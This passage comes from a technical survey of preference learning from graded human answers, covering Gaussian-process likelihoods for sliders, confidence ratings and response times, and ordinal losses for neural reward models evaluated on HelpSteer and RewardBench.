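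The example also shows how a badly placed "same" category distorts the estimated gap. A three-position slider with β = 2 has thresholds at ±1. If the person actually changes their answer at ±0.5, the learner will move the estimated gap to 1.57 after "A is better", when it should move it to 1.28.

The one remaining difference between the slider model and the threshold model is that the slider model limits ψ to 1 before adding the error. With σ = 0.35 and a step of 0.1, the slider then has only a 56% chance of landing at the end, however large the gap. Under the threshold likelihood, this chance approaches 100% as the gap grows, which seems more realistic. A GP version should therefore apply the limit after adding the error.

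### Continuous answers and hearing aids

A GP model of graded comparisons existed ten years before the robot slider. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen (2011), in *Efficient Preference Learning with Pairwise Continuous Observations and Gaussian Processes*, asked for a number π between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference and values near 1 mean a strong preference for the option *v* over *u*. Their likelihood is a Beta distribution, which covers exactly this range:

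$$\pi\sim\text{Beta}\big(\nu m,\ \nu(1-m)\big),\qquad m=\Phi\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

The mean *m* is the probability that a binary model would give to choosing *v*, and a larger ν means more consistent answers. The standard deviation of an answer is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\nu+1)}$, which is largest in the middle and shrinks towards the ends, whereas the robot slider has the same noise everywhere until saturation. The mean also approaches the ends gradually, so there is no saturation point.

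This likelihood has two drawbacks. Its derivatives contain ln π and ln(1 − π), which are infinite at π = 0 and π = 1 respectively, so the system has to move an answer of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards. Unlike the threshold likelihood, it also isn't always log-concave. An answer that strongly contradicts the current estimate can create a second peak in the posterior, and a Laplace approximation may then be centred on the wrong peak.

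Jensen and colleagues tested the model only on simulated answers about a function with three peaks, at 101 points. They drew the pairs at random and left active querying for future work. They generated the answers from the model itself, with ν set to 3, 10 or 30, and gave the binary learner only the side of 0.5 on which each answer fell. They then tested both learners on predicting binary choices.

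At the two noisier settings, the continuous learner with the correct noise level improved about as fast as a binary learner with error-free answers. It was only slightly slower when it had to estimate the noise. Underestimating the noise was harmful, but overestimating it did little damage. The robot pilot's noise in the middle of the scale corresponds to ν ≈ 7, so these tests cover a realistic range, though real answers may not follow a Beta distribution.

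Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, used this approach to tune hearing aids. Normally, a specialist adjusts the settings from the wearer's description of what sounds wrong, which is often vague. In Nielsen's system, the wearer compares two settings while listening, and the learner looks for the best one. It chooses the next setting by expected improvement, the average amount by which the new setting will beat the current best, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

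$$\text{EI}=\Delta\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

Here Δ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the gap in utility between the new setting and the current best. The usual version of this rule treats the utility of the current best as known, but Nielsen's version uses the joint posterior of both utilities because comparisons leave both uncertain. A setting expected to be 0.5 worse, with a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.20. One expected to be 0.1 worse, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 0.04, so the learner tries the first.

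In experiments with up to four parameters, the system found a good setting within 10 to 20 comparisons, and people significantly preferred it to one from a standard prescription. This shows that the whole system works with real listeners. It is weaker evidence that degrees of preference save questions, because the thesis bases that claim on the simulated example. The settings may also depend on the sound people heard, since one minute of a single track represented all music. Nielsen had the impression that people were less consistent in their first few answers, but the data didn't clearly confirm it.

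### Putting a price on the gap

A graded comparison can also have a unit. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) studied relative value queries, in which a person states the difference in value between two situations as a number. A heating system might ask how much money the household would have to save on electricity to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. The answer is an amount of money rather than a choice or a position on a bounded scale.

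This makes the GP simpler. If the answer is the utility gap plus Gaussian noise, the posterior is exactly a GP and needs no approximation. Let *D* be a matrix with one row per answer, containing 1 for item A, −1 for item B and 0 elsewhere. The posterior mean at a new item is

$$\mu(x_*)=\mathbf k_*^\top D^\top\left(DKD^\top+\sigma^2I\right)^{-1}\mathbf y$$

where **y** contains the stated differences. In the earlier example, if the person states a gap of 1 with noise of 0.71, the posterior gap has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.40. The five-grade answer "A is better" gave almost the same result, a mean of 0.77 and a variance of 0.45. The overall level of *f* is still unknown, but Perrault and Boutilier point out that the best heating policy doesn't depend on it.

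In the simulated households, an answer became noisier and more costly when the two situations differed in many ways or were unlike anything the person had experienced recently. Questions about nearly identical situations also carried an extra cost. The learner asked a question only if the expected improvement in the heating policy was worth more than the cost of asking. Over 1,000 hours, with weather data from Texas, it asked about 180 questions on average and earned a total reward of $892 after costs. A learner that asked a question every hour earned $664, because its questions cost $348 instead of $58.

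Only simulated people answered these questions, and their estimates were right on average. Real people might find it hard to put a price on one degree of warmth, or might give round numbers. The study also didn't compare these questions with binary or three-way ones.

### People use sliders differently

The same slider position can mean different things for different people. A cautious person may keep the slider near the middle, while an emphatic one may push it to the end for small differences. The saturation parameter β is meant to handle this, and the robot learns it separately for each person. If β is 1 for one person and 4 for another, a position of 0.5 means a reward gap of 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

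The learner can estimate β because it affects how often the slider reaches the end. For random pairs of unrelated items, with the pilot study's slider noise added before the limit is applied, the first person would push the slider to the end 51% of the time and the second 6%. A GP version could fit β the same way as thresholds, preferably with a prior if there are only ten answers.

But one parameter can only stretch or shrink the scale. Some people may use just the middle and the two ends, so their slider positions don't change linearly with the reward gap. Freely spaced thresholds could describe these people, but the model would have more parameters to learn. For people who favour the centre of the scale, Jensen and colleagues suggest a more flexible link function. Other people may favour whichever movement appears on the left or plays last. Symmetric thresholds can't represent this bias,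 so the model would need an offset, and the system should show the items in random order.

Like ROIAL's fixed thresholds, the parameter can't adjust if the user's standards change during the session. Someone who pushes the slider to the end on the first question can't report a larger gap later, and may answer more cautiously as a result.

The parameter also doesn't make different people's utilities comparable. If one person's answers are all twice as far from the middle as another's, the first person may care twice as much or may just tend to move the slider further. This doesn't matter if a robot serves one person, but it does if the robot has to weigh several people's wishes.

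People probably differ in how precisely they place the slider. Wilde and colleagues used the same noise level, 0.35, for every participant, chosen because it best predicted the answers of three people in the pilot study. They consider this estimate high and think it may mean the model is inaccurate. Some of what the model treats as random error could be a consistent habit that a better model would learn.

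## Binary choices with a stated level of confidence

Some systems keep the binary choice and also ask the person how sure they are. A high confidence rating can mean either that the utility gap is large or that the choice is reliable, and these two interpretations lead to different models.

### One function and two likelihoods

Wu and colleagues, who read the rating as the size of the gap, use a single latent function *f*, and each trial gives two pieces of data about it. With *d* = *f*(A) − *f*(B), the choice has the usual probit likelihood, Φ(*d*/$c_p$) for choosing A. The rating has a likelihood of its own, which depends only on the absolute gap |*d*|. In the notation of the threshold model, one can write it as

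$$P(\text{rating}=j\mid f)=\Phi\left(\frac{b_j-|d|}{c_r}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{b_{j-1}-|d|}{c_r}\right)$$

where $c_r$ is the noise of the ratings and the thresholds $b_j$ divide the possible gap sizes into levels of confidence. Wu and colleagues learn these cut points from the data, so the model can adapt to someone who uses the top rating freely.

The variational objective adds the two kinds of data together:

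$$\sum_n \mathbb E_q\big[\ln P(\text{choice}_n\mid f)\big]+\sum_n \mathbb E_q\big[\ln P(\text{rating}_n\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

Fitting means finding the Gaussian *q*, the thresholds and the other parameters that maximize this total. Each gap is Gaussian under *q*, so every term in the two sums is an integral over one variable, which a computer can approximate quickly. If the person skips a rating, the total omits the term for that rating but keeps the term for the choice.

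The rating doesn't show which item is better, since |*d*| is the same for *d* = 2 and *d* = −2. The likelihood of a top rating is lowest at *d* = 0 and rises on both sides, so the rating alone would give the posterior two peaks. The choice normally rules out one peak, but if a confident choice contradicts many earlier answers, both may remain, and a single Gaussian can describe only one of them well.

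Adding the terms also assumes that the errors in the choice and the stated confidence are independent, as ROIAL assumes for a grade and a comparison. But someone might form a single impression of the difference between A and B, then report its sign as their choice and its size as their confidence. The two answers together would then be a graded comparison with an even number of grades, from "B, very sure" to "A, very sure", and the likelihood from the previous section would fit it exactly.

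### Three experiments, two with ratings

Wu and colleagues tested mixed likelihoods on data from three tasks with human participants.

| Task | Second source of information | People who gave the data | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting geometric errors in virtual reality caused by a wrong camera position | Prior knowledge about the answers | 900 answers in total | Active, but on a model fitted to those answers |
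| Judging surface roughness by touch | Confidence ratings | 5 people | Refitted existing data |
| Choosing between robot gaits | Confidence ratings | 1 person, an author of the paper | Refitted existing data |

The visual task had no confidence ratings. Its second likelihood expressed what the researchers knew in advance. For example, a designer who knows that nobody can see an error of zero can add a term that keeps *f* near the matching value at that point. This prior knowledge made active learning faster, but a model fitted to the 900 answers, not a person, answered the questions that the learner chose.

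In the other two tasks, participants rated their confidence on a Likert scale, a set of ordered levels. Adding the ratings improved the fit for roughness and the learning of gait preferences. The paper charts the changes in predictive accuracy using the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the F1 score (a measure of correct classification), but does not give the numbers in the text.

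The gait result is the closest to reward learning, but it is weak evidence because one person, who knew what the study was about, gave all the answers. Neither task with ratings used active question selection, so the experiments also can't show how many questions a rating would save in a live session. A rating might save fewer there than in refitted data, because an active learner would already be asking about informative pairs.

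### Confidence as answer noise

In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) used the other reading to learn from people's live answers which game-controller vibrations they liked. Each vibration lasted three seconds and had four parameters: intensity, the balance between two motors, pulse rhythm and the share of each cycle that a pulse filled. The participant felt two vibrations, chose one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

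The rating *c* sets the noise of that comparison:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2\lambda^2+u(c)^2}}\right)$$

Here λ is a small constant for errors not reflected in the rating. The researchers chose the values of *u* from pilot studies and simulations. The last column shows the effect of each value for a utility gap of 1, leaving out λ.

| Rating | Noise *u* | Chance of choosing the better item |
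|---|---|---|
| 1, very unsure | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5, very sure | 0.01 | almost 100% |

So the model gives almost no weight to an answer rated 1 and treats an answer rated 5 as practically certain. Treating a 5 this way seems risky, because if someone presses the wrong button and rates the choice 5, only λ allows for the mistake.

The learner chose each pair by information gain. It couldn't know the next confidence rating, so it assumed the same noise for every candidate pair. This probably wastes some questions. Suppose a person can hardly feel any difference between vibrations in one part of the space and rates their confidence in every choice there 1. These answers teach the model almost nothing, so its uncertainty there stays high. Because the learner calculates information gain as if the next answer will have typical noise, it returns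 to these pairs, which are like the fair coins in the first section. Zhang and colleagues say that their system learns where confidence is high and can avoid ambiguous regions, but the model has no function that predicts confidence for an untried pair. A second GP for the noise could provide one.

Thirteen people each answered 40 questions, which took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average. They then compared four more pairs, and the model correctly predicted 48 of the 52 choices (92.3%). This test was easy because the system picked pairs that it expected to differ clearly, such as its best vibration against its worst, and the fourth pair repeated the second with the positions swapped. In a harder test, participants tuned a vibration by hand to their liking. On average, its learned utility was higher than that of 81.2% of all possible vibrations. That is a good result for 40 answers, although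 a perfect model would come closer to 100%.

The study had no version without ratings, so it doesn't show whether they helped. Participants' agreement that the rating helped them decide was 5.62 out of 7, but their answers varied much more than on the other questions. The simulation can't show whether ratings help either, because the simulated person always chose the better item and gave a confidence in proportion to the utility gap. The rating therefore measured exactly what Wu and colleagues take it to measure, while the learner treated it as noise.

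### Sure of a small difference

The two readings differ when someone is certain about a preference that hardly matters to them. For example, a shopper always picks a black phone over the same phone in white, without hesitating, but would take the white one for a tiny discount. The true utility gap between the two phones is 0.2.

Suppose the two phones' utilities are unrelated under the prior and each has variance 1. For the gap reading, the table uses three confidence levels with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, rating noise of 0.5, and choice noise of 0.71. For the noise reading, it uses Zhang and colleagues' values for ratings of 5 and 1, again without λ.

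| Reading of the rating | Answer | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Black | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Size of the gap | Black, top rating | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Size of the gap | Black, lowest rating | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Answer noise | Black, top rating | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer noise | Black, lowest rating | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The shopper gives the top rating. A model that treats this rating as the size of the utility gap estimates 2.0, ten times the true value. This does no harm if the model only has to pick a colour. But if the black phone costs the equivalent of 1.5 units of utility more, the model will recommend it even though the shopper would rather have the white one. The error also spreads through the kernel to every other item that shares the colour.

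Under the noise reading the estimate is 1.1, which is also too high, but it is just the average size of a gap under the prior. The model has learned that black is better but not by how much, so a later answer involving the discount can easily correct the estimate.

Learning the thresholds helps only partly. If the shopper is sure about everything, the top threshold will fall, and a top rating will then give little information about the size of the gap. But if they are sure about both colours, which matter little, and battery life, which matters a lot, no single set of thresholds can distinguish the small gaps from the large ones.

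Binary choices without ratings have a similar problem. With a gap of 0.2 and a fixed noise of 0.71, the model predicts that the shopper will choose black only 61% of the time. If they choose it 20 times out of 20, the model raises its estimate of the gap to fit. Under the noise reading, with every choice rated 5, the 19 answers after the first would change almost nothing.

The noise reading has the opposite weakness. When a person hesitates because two gaits are about equally good, "unsure" is useful information, but the noise reading makes little use of it. In the table, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 under the gap reading but stays at 1.4 under the noise reading, almost as large as before the question.

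### Other reasons to hesitate

People can also be unsure about a large gap. An exoskeleton wearer might stumble for an unrelated reason during one of two gaits, or two items might be so unlike that it is hard to know where to begin. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build their model around this second case. They assume that people answer most reliably when two items are neither nearly identical nor entirely different. The person has an ideal item **w**, and the probability of choosing **p** over **q** is

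$$P=g\left(\frac{\|\mathbf w-\mathbf q\|^2-\|\mathbf w-\mathbf p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|\mathbf w-\mathbf q\|^4+\|\mathbf w-\mathbf p\|^4}}\right)$$

where *g* is a link function such as the logistic sigmoid. The numerator is the difference between the squared distances to the ideal item, which plays the part of the utility gap. The denominator grows as the items get further from the ideal. With σ₀ = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 give the nearer item a 67% chance, while distances of 10 and 13 give it only 55%, although the gap is 3 in both cases. If a person in the second case reported low confidence, a model that reads confidence as a gap would wrongly move the two utilities together.

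This method, which doesn't use a GP, predicts how reliable an answer will be from the items themselves instead of asking for a confidence rating. This avoids the extra question and lets the learner avoid asking about confusing pairs. A GP system that collects ratings could use them to check whether such a rule fits a particular person.

Few existing systems let a person say that they can't compare two items. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) lists nine optimisers that learn from ratings, selections or rankings. One of them models indifference, and none models incomplete preferences, where a person has no settled view of which item is better. A low confidence rating may therefore be the only way to report indifference or an incomplete preference.

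### Response time as a second signal

A system can also measure hesitation without asking about it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that people often respond faster when their preference is stronger. Unlike ratings, response times require no extra effort from the person, and most computer-based studies already record them.

The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares A and B, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better item, and they answer when it reaches a barrier at +*a* (choose A) or −*a* (choose B). *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the drift equal to the reward gap *d*. With random steps of unit variance per unit of time, the model gives

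$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}},\qquad \mathbb E[T]=\frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

If one ignores the time *T*, what remains is a logistic model of the choice. The table shows both quantities for *a* = 1.

| Gap *d* | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, how often the person chooses A changes a lot, but the average response time hardly changes. From 2 to 4, the person chooses A almost every time, but the average time halves. Response times therefore add the most information when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-Based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) found the same for linear utilities. In its simulations based on three real datasets, the learner was significantly faster with response times than with choices alone.

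A single time is very noisy. For *d* = 0 and *a* = 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so one slow answer is weak evidence about that pair. A GP can make better use of such data because it pools the times from many similar pairs.

Combining the two is difficult because the exact likelihood of the drift-diffusion model is hard to compute and differentiate. *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues, 2024) offers two solutions. One stacks GP models. The other replaces the exact likelihood with a smooth approximation, based on a three-parameter family of skewed distributions, which a GP can use like any other likelihood. On three human datasets covering perception and preferences, the models with response times estimated the latent function and predicted unseen choices better than the baselines. This is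 broader support for a second signal than Wu and colleagues' gait data from one person, but it doesn't show what would happen if a robot used such a model to choose its questions.

Response times need correcting before they can be used to estimate utility. The measured time includes the time needed to perceive the options, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* treats as a separate quantity. When each robot movement lasts 20 seconds, perception time could easily obscure decision time, and someone may have decided before the second movement ends. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) accounts for users who have stopped paying attention, whose response times no longer depend on the items. A model that ignored inattention would infer strong preferences from these users' quick, careless answers.

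This model would also be wrong about the shopper, who picks the black phone at once. Its drift is the utility gap, so a quick answer leads to a large estimate of that gap.

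## Graded answers about text and language models

A GP can learn preferences over texts as it does over gaits, as long as each text has a vector of features. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (Simpson, Gao and Gurevych, 2019) uses a GP to find the answer or summary that best suits a particular reader. It uses active querying to choose pairs of texts, but the reader's answers are binary because they only pick the better text in each pair. Later work has mostly moved to neural reward models, which often learn from graded comparisons but seldom use a GP.

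### Ten questions about a hundred answers

Simpson and colleagues took questions about Apple products, cooking and travel from the Stack Exchange forums. Each question had about 100 candidate answers, including the accepted one. An existing neural network, COALA, picks out aspects of the question, and each feature measures how well an answer covers one aspect. COALA also predicts each answer's relevance, and the GP uses these predictions as its prior mean instead of the usual zero. The learner therefore starts from a generic ranking and adapts it to the reader.

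The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was the accepted one after ten comparisons. Expected improvement, the rule from the hearing-aid system, pairs the current best answer with the most promising challenger.

| Method | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA alone, no questions | 31.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| GP, random pairs | 35.2% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| GP, information gain | 30.2% | 37.2% | 46.9% |
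| GP, expected improvement | 61.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Asking ten questions chosen by information gain gave worse results than asking none. Simpson and colleagues explain that the learner starts by comparing mediocre answers, and that what it learns from them can disturb its estimates for similar but better ones. A reader who wants one good answer needs questions chosen for reward optimisation rather than information gain.

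The prior also mattered. When the system averaged COALA's predictions with the GP's only after the questions, expected improvement reached just 37% to 47%.

Simulated readers made all the judgments. They scored each text by its word overlap with the accepted answer and chose the higher-scoring text in 83% of pairs. But the accepted answer overlaps perfectly with itself, so it would beat an answer with an overlap of 0.2 in 99.97% of comparisons. These results probably overstate how well expected improvement would work with real readers, who might like several answers about equally. In the simulation, the method only has to include the accepted answer in one comparison for that answer to win.

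Summaries of news articles were harder. Each topic had 10,000 candidate summaries, each described by 205 features, most of which recorded whether a common word pair was present. The simulated readers were right in only 58% of comparisons, about as often as people in an earlier study. If every pair of summaries were equally hard to compare, each answer would carry only 0.02 bits of information. On one data set, ten comparisons raised a quality score for the top-ranked summaries from 0.556 to 0.583 (1 is perfect), and a hundred raised it to 0.695.

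The researchers also used the learned utilities as the reward for a program that writes summaries. In a separate test, they gave the same low reward to more and more of the worst summaries. The program's output improved until about 90% of the summaries had that reward. This supports the reasoning behind ROIAL's region of avoidance.

### How a neural reward model uses a grade

Simpson and colleagues wanted to serve one reader at a time, whereas the reward models behind today's chatbots usually pool many people's judgements into a single reward. Such a model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number for a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce responses with a high reward.

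The standard training loss for one comparison is −ln *g*(*d*), where *d* is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other and *g* is the logistic sigmoid. The GP models use a comparison likelihood of the same form, but with a different link function and a prior over the utilities.

Annotators often say how much better one response is than another, but developers don't always use this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Llama team at Meta collected four degrees of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the others.

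Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list three common ways to include the degree:

- **Margin:** −ln *g*(*d* − *m*), where *m* is larger for a stronger preference.
- **Scaling:** −*m* ln *g*(*d*), which has the same effect as repeating a strong preference *m* times in the data.
- **Soft labels:** −*p* ln *g*(*d*) − (1 − *p*) ln *g*(−*d*), where *p* might be 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better".

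They propose the threshold likelihood instead, applied to *d* with a sigmoid link. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards, where negative numbers mean a downward push. It uses *m* = 1 for "slightly better" and *m* = 3 for "significantly better", the soft labels above, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Loss | Slightly better, *d* = 1 | Slightly better, *d* = 5 | Significantly better, *d* = 1 | Significantly better, *d* = 5 |
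|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Scaling | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft labels | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Thresholds | 0 | −0.96 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

If the model has a gap of 5 and the annotator says "slightly better", only soft labels and thresholds reduce the gap. The margin loss treats the answer as "at least slightly better". It equals the threshold loss for the event of the annotator giving this grade or a higher one, with the thresholds fixed in advance.

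### Grades as shares of a population

Liu and colleagues give soft labels a theoretical basis. They treat a grade as a number *Z* between 0 and 1 and assume that its average over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd.

The soft-label loss is linear in *Z*, so its expected value is the same for coarse and fine grades. Only the random variation of the labels changes. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, if annotators answer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise answer 0.5, the average is the same but the variance falls to 0.06. With labels spaced 0.25 apart, it can fall to 0.01.

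From this, Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the error for new data. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

Its main weakness is that annotators can easily violate its assumption. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, but most would call it only slightly better. The grade then implies that 75% of people prefer the response, when the true share is close to 100%. As in the shopper's case, people are sure of their preference even though the difference is small. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, though annotators may find this share hard to estimate.

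Their experiments can't test the assumption, because a large reward model produced the labels in a way that satisfies it. They trained two small language models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
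| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The third level produced most of the gain, much as the first few grades supplied most of the information in the earlier calculations. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on new pairs from the same source as the training data.

### Preference strengths from people

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested graded comparisons from real annotators. Three to five people judged most pairs of responses, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for one side or the other, with no option for a tie. They agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely. This raised kappa to 0.843, an increase expected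 from any filter that removes disagreement.

They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs. On RewardBench, the binary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Using the degree of preference therefore helped with the scaled loss but not with the margin loss. The gain was small, and the table of results doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

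The same annotators had graded each response for helpfulness on a five-level scale. A model trained to predict these grades as plain numbers scored 93.0, slightly more than the best model trained on comparisons alone. Training on the grades first and then on scaled comparisons gave 93.7. In 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them. This fits ROIAL's use of comparisons to separate items within a grade.

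A larger successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models because the top scores had passed 95% and formatting revealed the answer to some questions. They trained their own standard reward models with the scaled loss because of the earlier result, so the larger data set didn't provide a new test of that result.

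Afsharrad and colleagues compared the losses on both HelpSteer data sets, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each loss, the table shows the average of the six results on RewardBench and the average of the six on RM-Bench, a harder test.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaling | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
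| Thresholds, unconstrained | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Symmetric thresholds have the best averages, but they beat the best of the three older losses in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. The last row also suggests that chance plays a large part. The unconstrained version adds just three parameters to a model with billions and can represent anything the symmetric version can, yet it scored more than three points lower on both tests.

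The threshold model also predicts the grade itself. On a HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, graded on a seven-level scale, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 85% within one level on held-out data, which doesn't match the 72.5% in its table. Always guessing "equal" would be within one level for about 55% of pairs in the full HelpSteer2 data, so 72.5% is a modest improvement if the test set is similar.

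Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the model's average mistake, measured as a reward gap, was 87% smaller than with the binary loss. This comparison means little unless both models use the same reward scale. They prove that if a model puts every training gap in the right interval, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same factor greater than 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore penalise large thresholds, which keeps the rewards small and so also shrinks the measured mistakes. In a GP, the fixed prior variance keeps the utilities from growing without limit.

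### Choosing which responses to compare

None of these experiments with graded labels used active question selection. Active selection depends on measuring uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys how researchers do this for neural reward models trained on binary comparisons.

The most common approach is an ensemble. Several small networks take the same embedding, the vector with which a language model represents a text, as input, and each predicts a reward. The spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so the networks could differ by arbitrary constants. The training loss in *RewardUQ* discourages this by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.

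*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. This can overstate the uncertainty about which response is better. Suppose three networks give response A rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and response B rewards of 0, 1 and 2, in that order. With intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean, A's runs from 1 to 3 and B's from 0 to 2, so they overlap. But A's reward is exactly 1 higher in all three networks. An active learner should therefore use the spread of the difference between the two rewards, as the mini-golf system did.

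Another approach freezes the language model and applies the Laplace approximation to its last layer. If **z**(*x*) is the embedding of a text and the reward is **w** · **z**(*x*), a Gaussian prior on the weights **w** with variance τ² gives

$$k(x,x')=\tau^2\,\mathbf z(x)\cdot\mathbf z(x')$$

so this reward model is a GP with a linear kernel. The reward can still be a complicated function of the text, because the embedding is. If the posterior of the weights has mean $\hat{\mathbf w}$ and covariance Σ, the gap between two responses has mean and variance

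$$\Delta=\hat{\mathbf w}\cdot(\mathbf z_A-\mathbf z_B),\qquad s^2=(\mathbf z_A-\mathbf z_B)^\top\Sigma\,(\mathbf z_A-\mathbf z_B)$$

The learner could choose graded comparisons by putting these into the information gain for an ordinal label, with the gap replacing the utility.

*RewardUQ* found that the language model's size and starting point had the largest effect on performance. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, which most earlier work had not done. A better embedding may therefore improve active learning more than a more elaborate measure of uncertainty would.

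### Planning all the questions in advance

A system can also choose its questions before anyone answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, assume a linear reward and show people lists of responses. In one version, people give each response a noisy numerical score, and in the other they rank the list. The system asks about list *i* with probability $\pi_i$ and chooses these probabilities to maximise

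$$\log\det\left(\sum_i \pi_i A_iA_i^\top\right)$$

For scores, the columns of $A_i$ are the feature vectors of the responses. For rankings, they are the differences between those vectors, because a ranking gives information only about differences in reward.

In an example from the paper, only one of 1,000 lists has any information about the second of three features. A learner that asks 300 questions at random has a 26% chance of reaching that list. When the answers are scores, the optimal design assigns half of the questions to it.

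With scores and Gaussian noise, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the answers, so a learner loses nothing by choosing all the questions in advance. With ordered grades and comparisons, the variance does depend on the answers, so a learner that adapts its questions to earlier answers can do better. The paper proves error bounds of a similar form for scores and rankings, but these bounds don't show which format needs fewer answers.

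### Which systems have all three elements

| System for text | GP | Graded answers | Active querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bayesian last layer with active selection | Yes, with a linear kernel | No | Yes |
| Ensembles with active selection | No | No | Yes |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | No | Numerical scores or rankings | Planned in advance |
| HelpSteer reward models | No | Yes | No |
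| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, simulated | No |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

We found no system for text that combines a GP, graded answers and active querying. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the literature on reward models is large and grows quickly. The parts are available, since the threshold likelihood needs only the mean and variance of the gap, and a Bayesian last layer provides both.

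### Obstacles to a GP for text

The first obstacle is computing time. The HelpSteer3 pairs contain up to 80,952 responses, and a standard GP over all of them would take about 4 million times as long as one over the 500 gaits that ROIAL handled in each round. Simpson and colleagues avoided this computation with a scalable form of variational inference, which updated their model in about one second on an ordinary desktop computer. With a Bayesian last layer, the size of the covariance matrix depends on the number of embedding dimensions, not the number of answers.

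High-dimensional embeddings also cause trouble for the squared exponential kernel. Suppose a text has 1,000 independent features, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two random texts then averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of only 89, so nearly all texts are about equally far apart. If the lengthscale gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.37, most other pairs get between 0.35 and 0.39. The kernel then barely separates similar texts from different ones, which leaves the GP little basis for generalising from some answers rather than others. Real embeddings are less extreme because their features are correlated, and Simpson and colleagues got the kernel to work with 205 features, but the problem is still a reason to prefer a linear kernel or to reduce the number of dimensions first.

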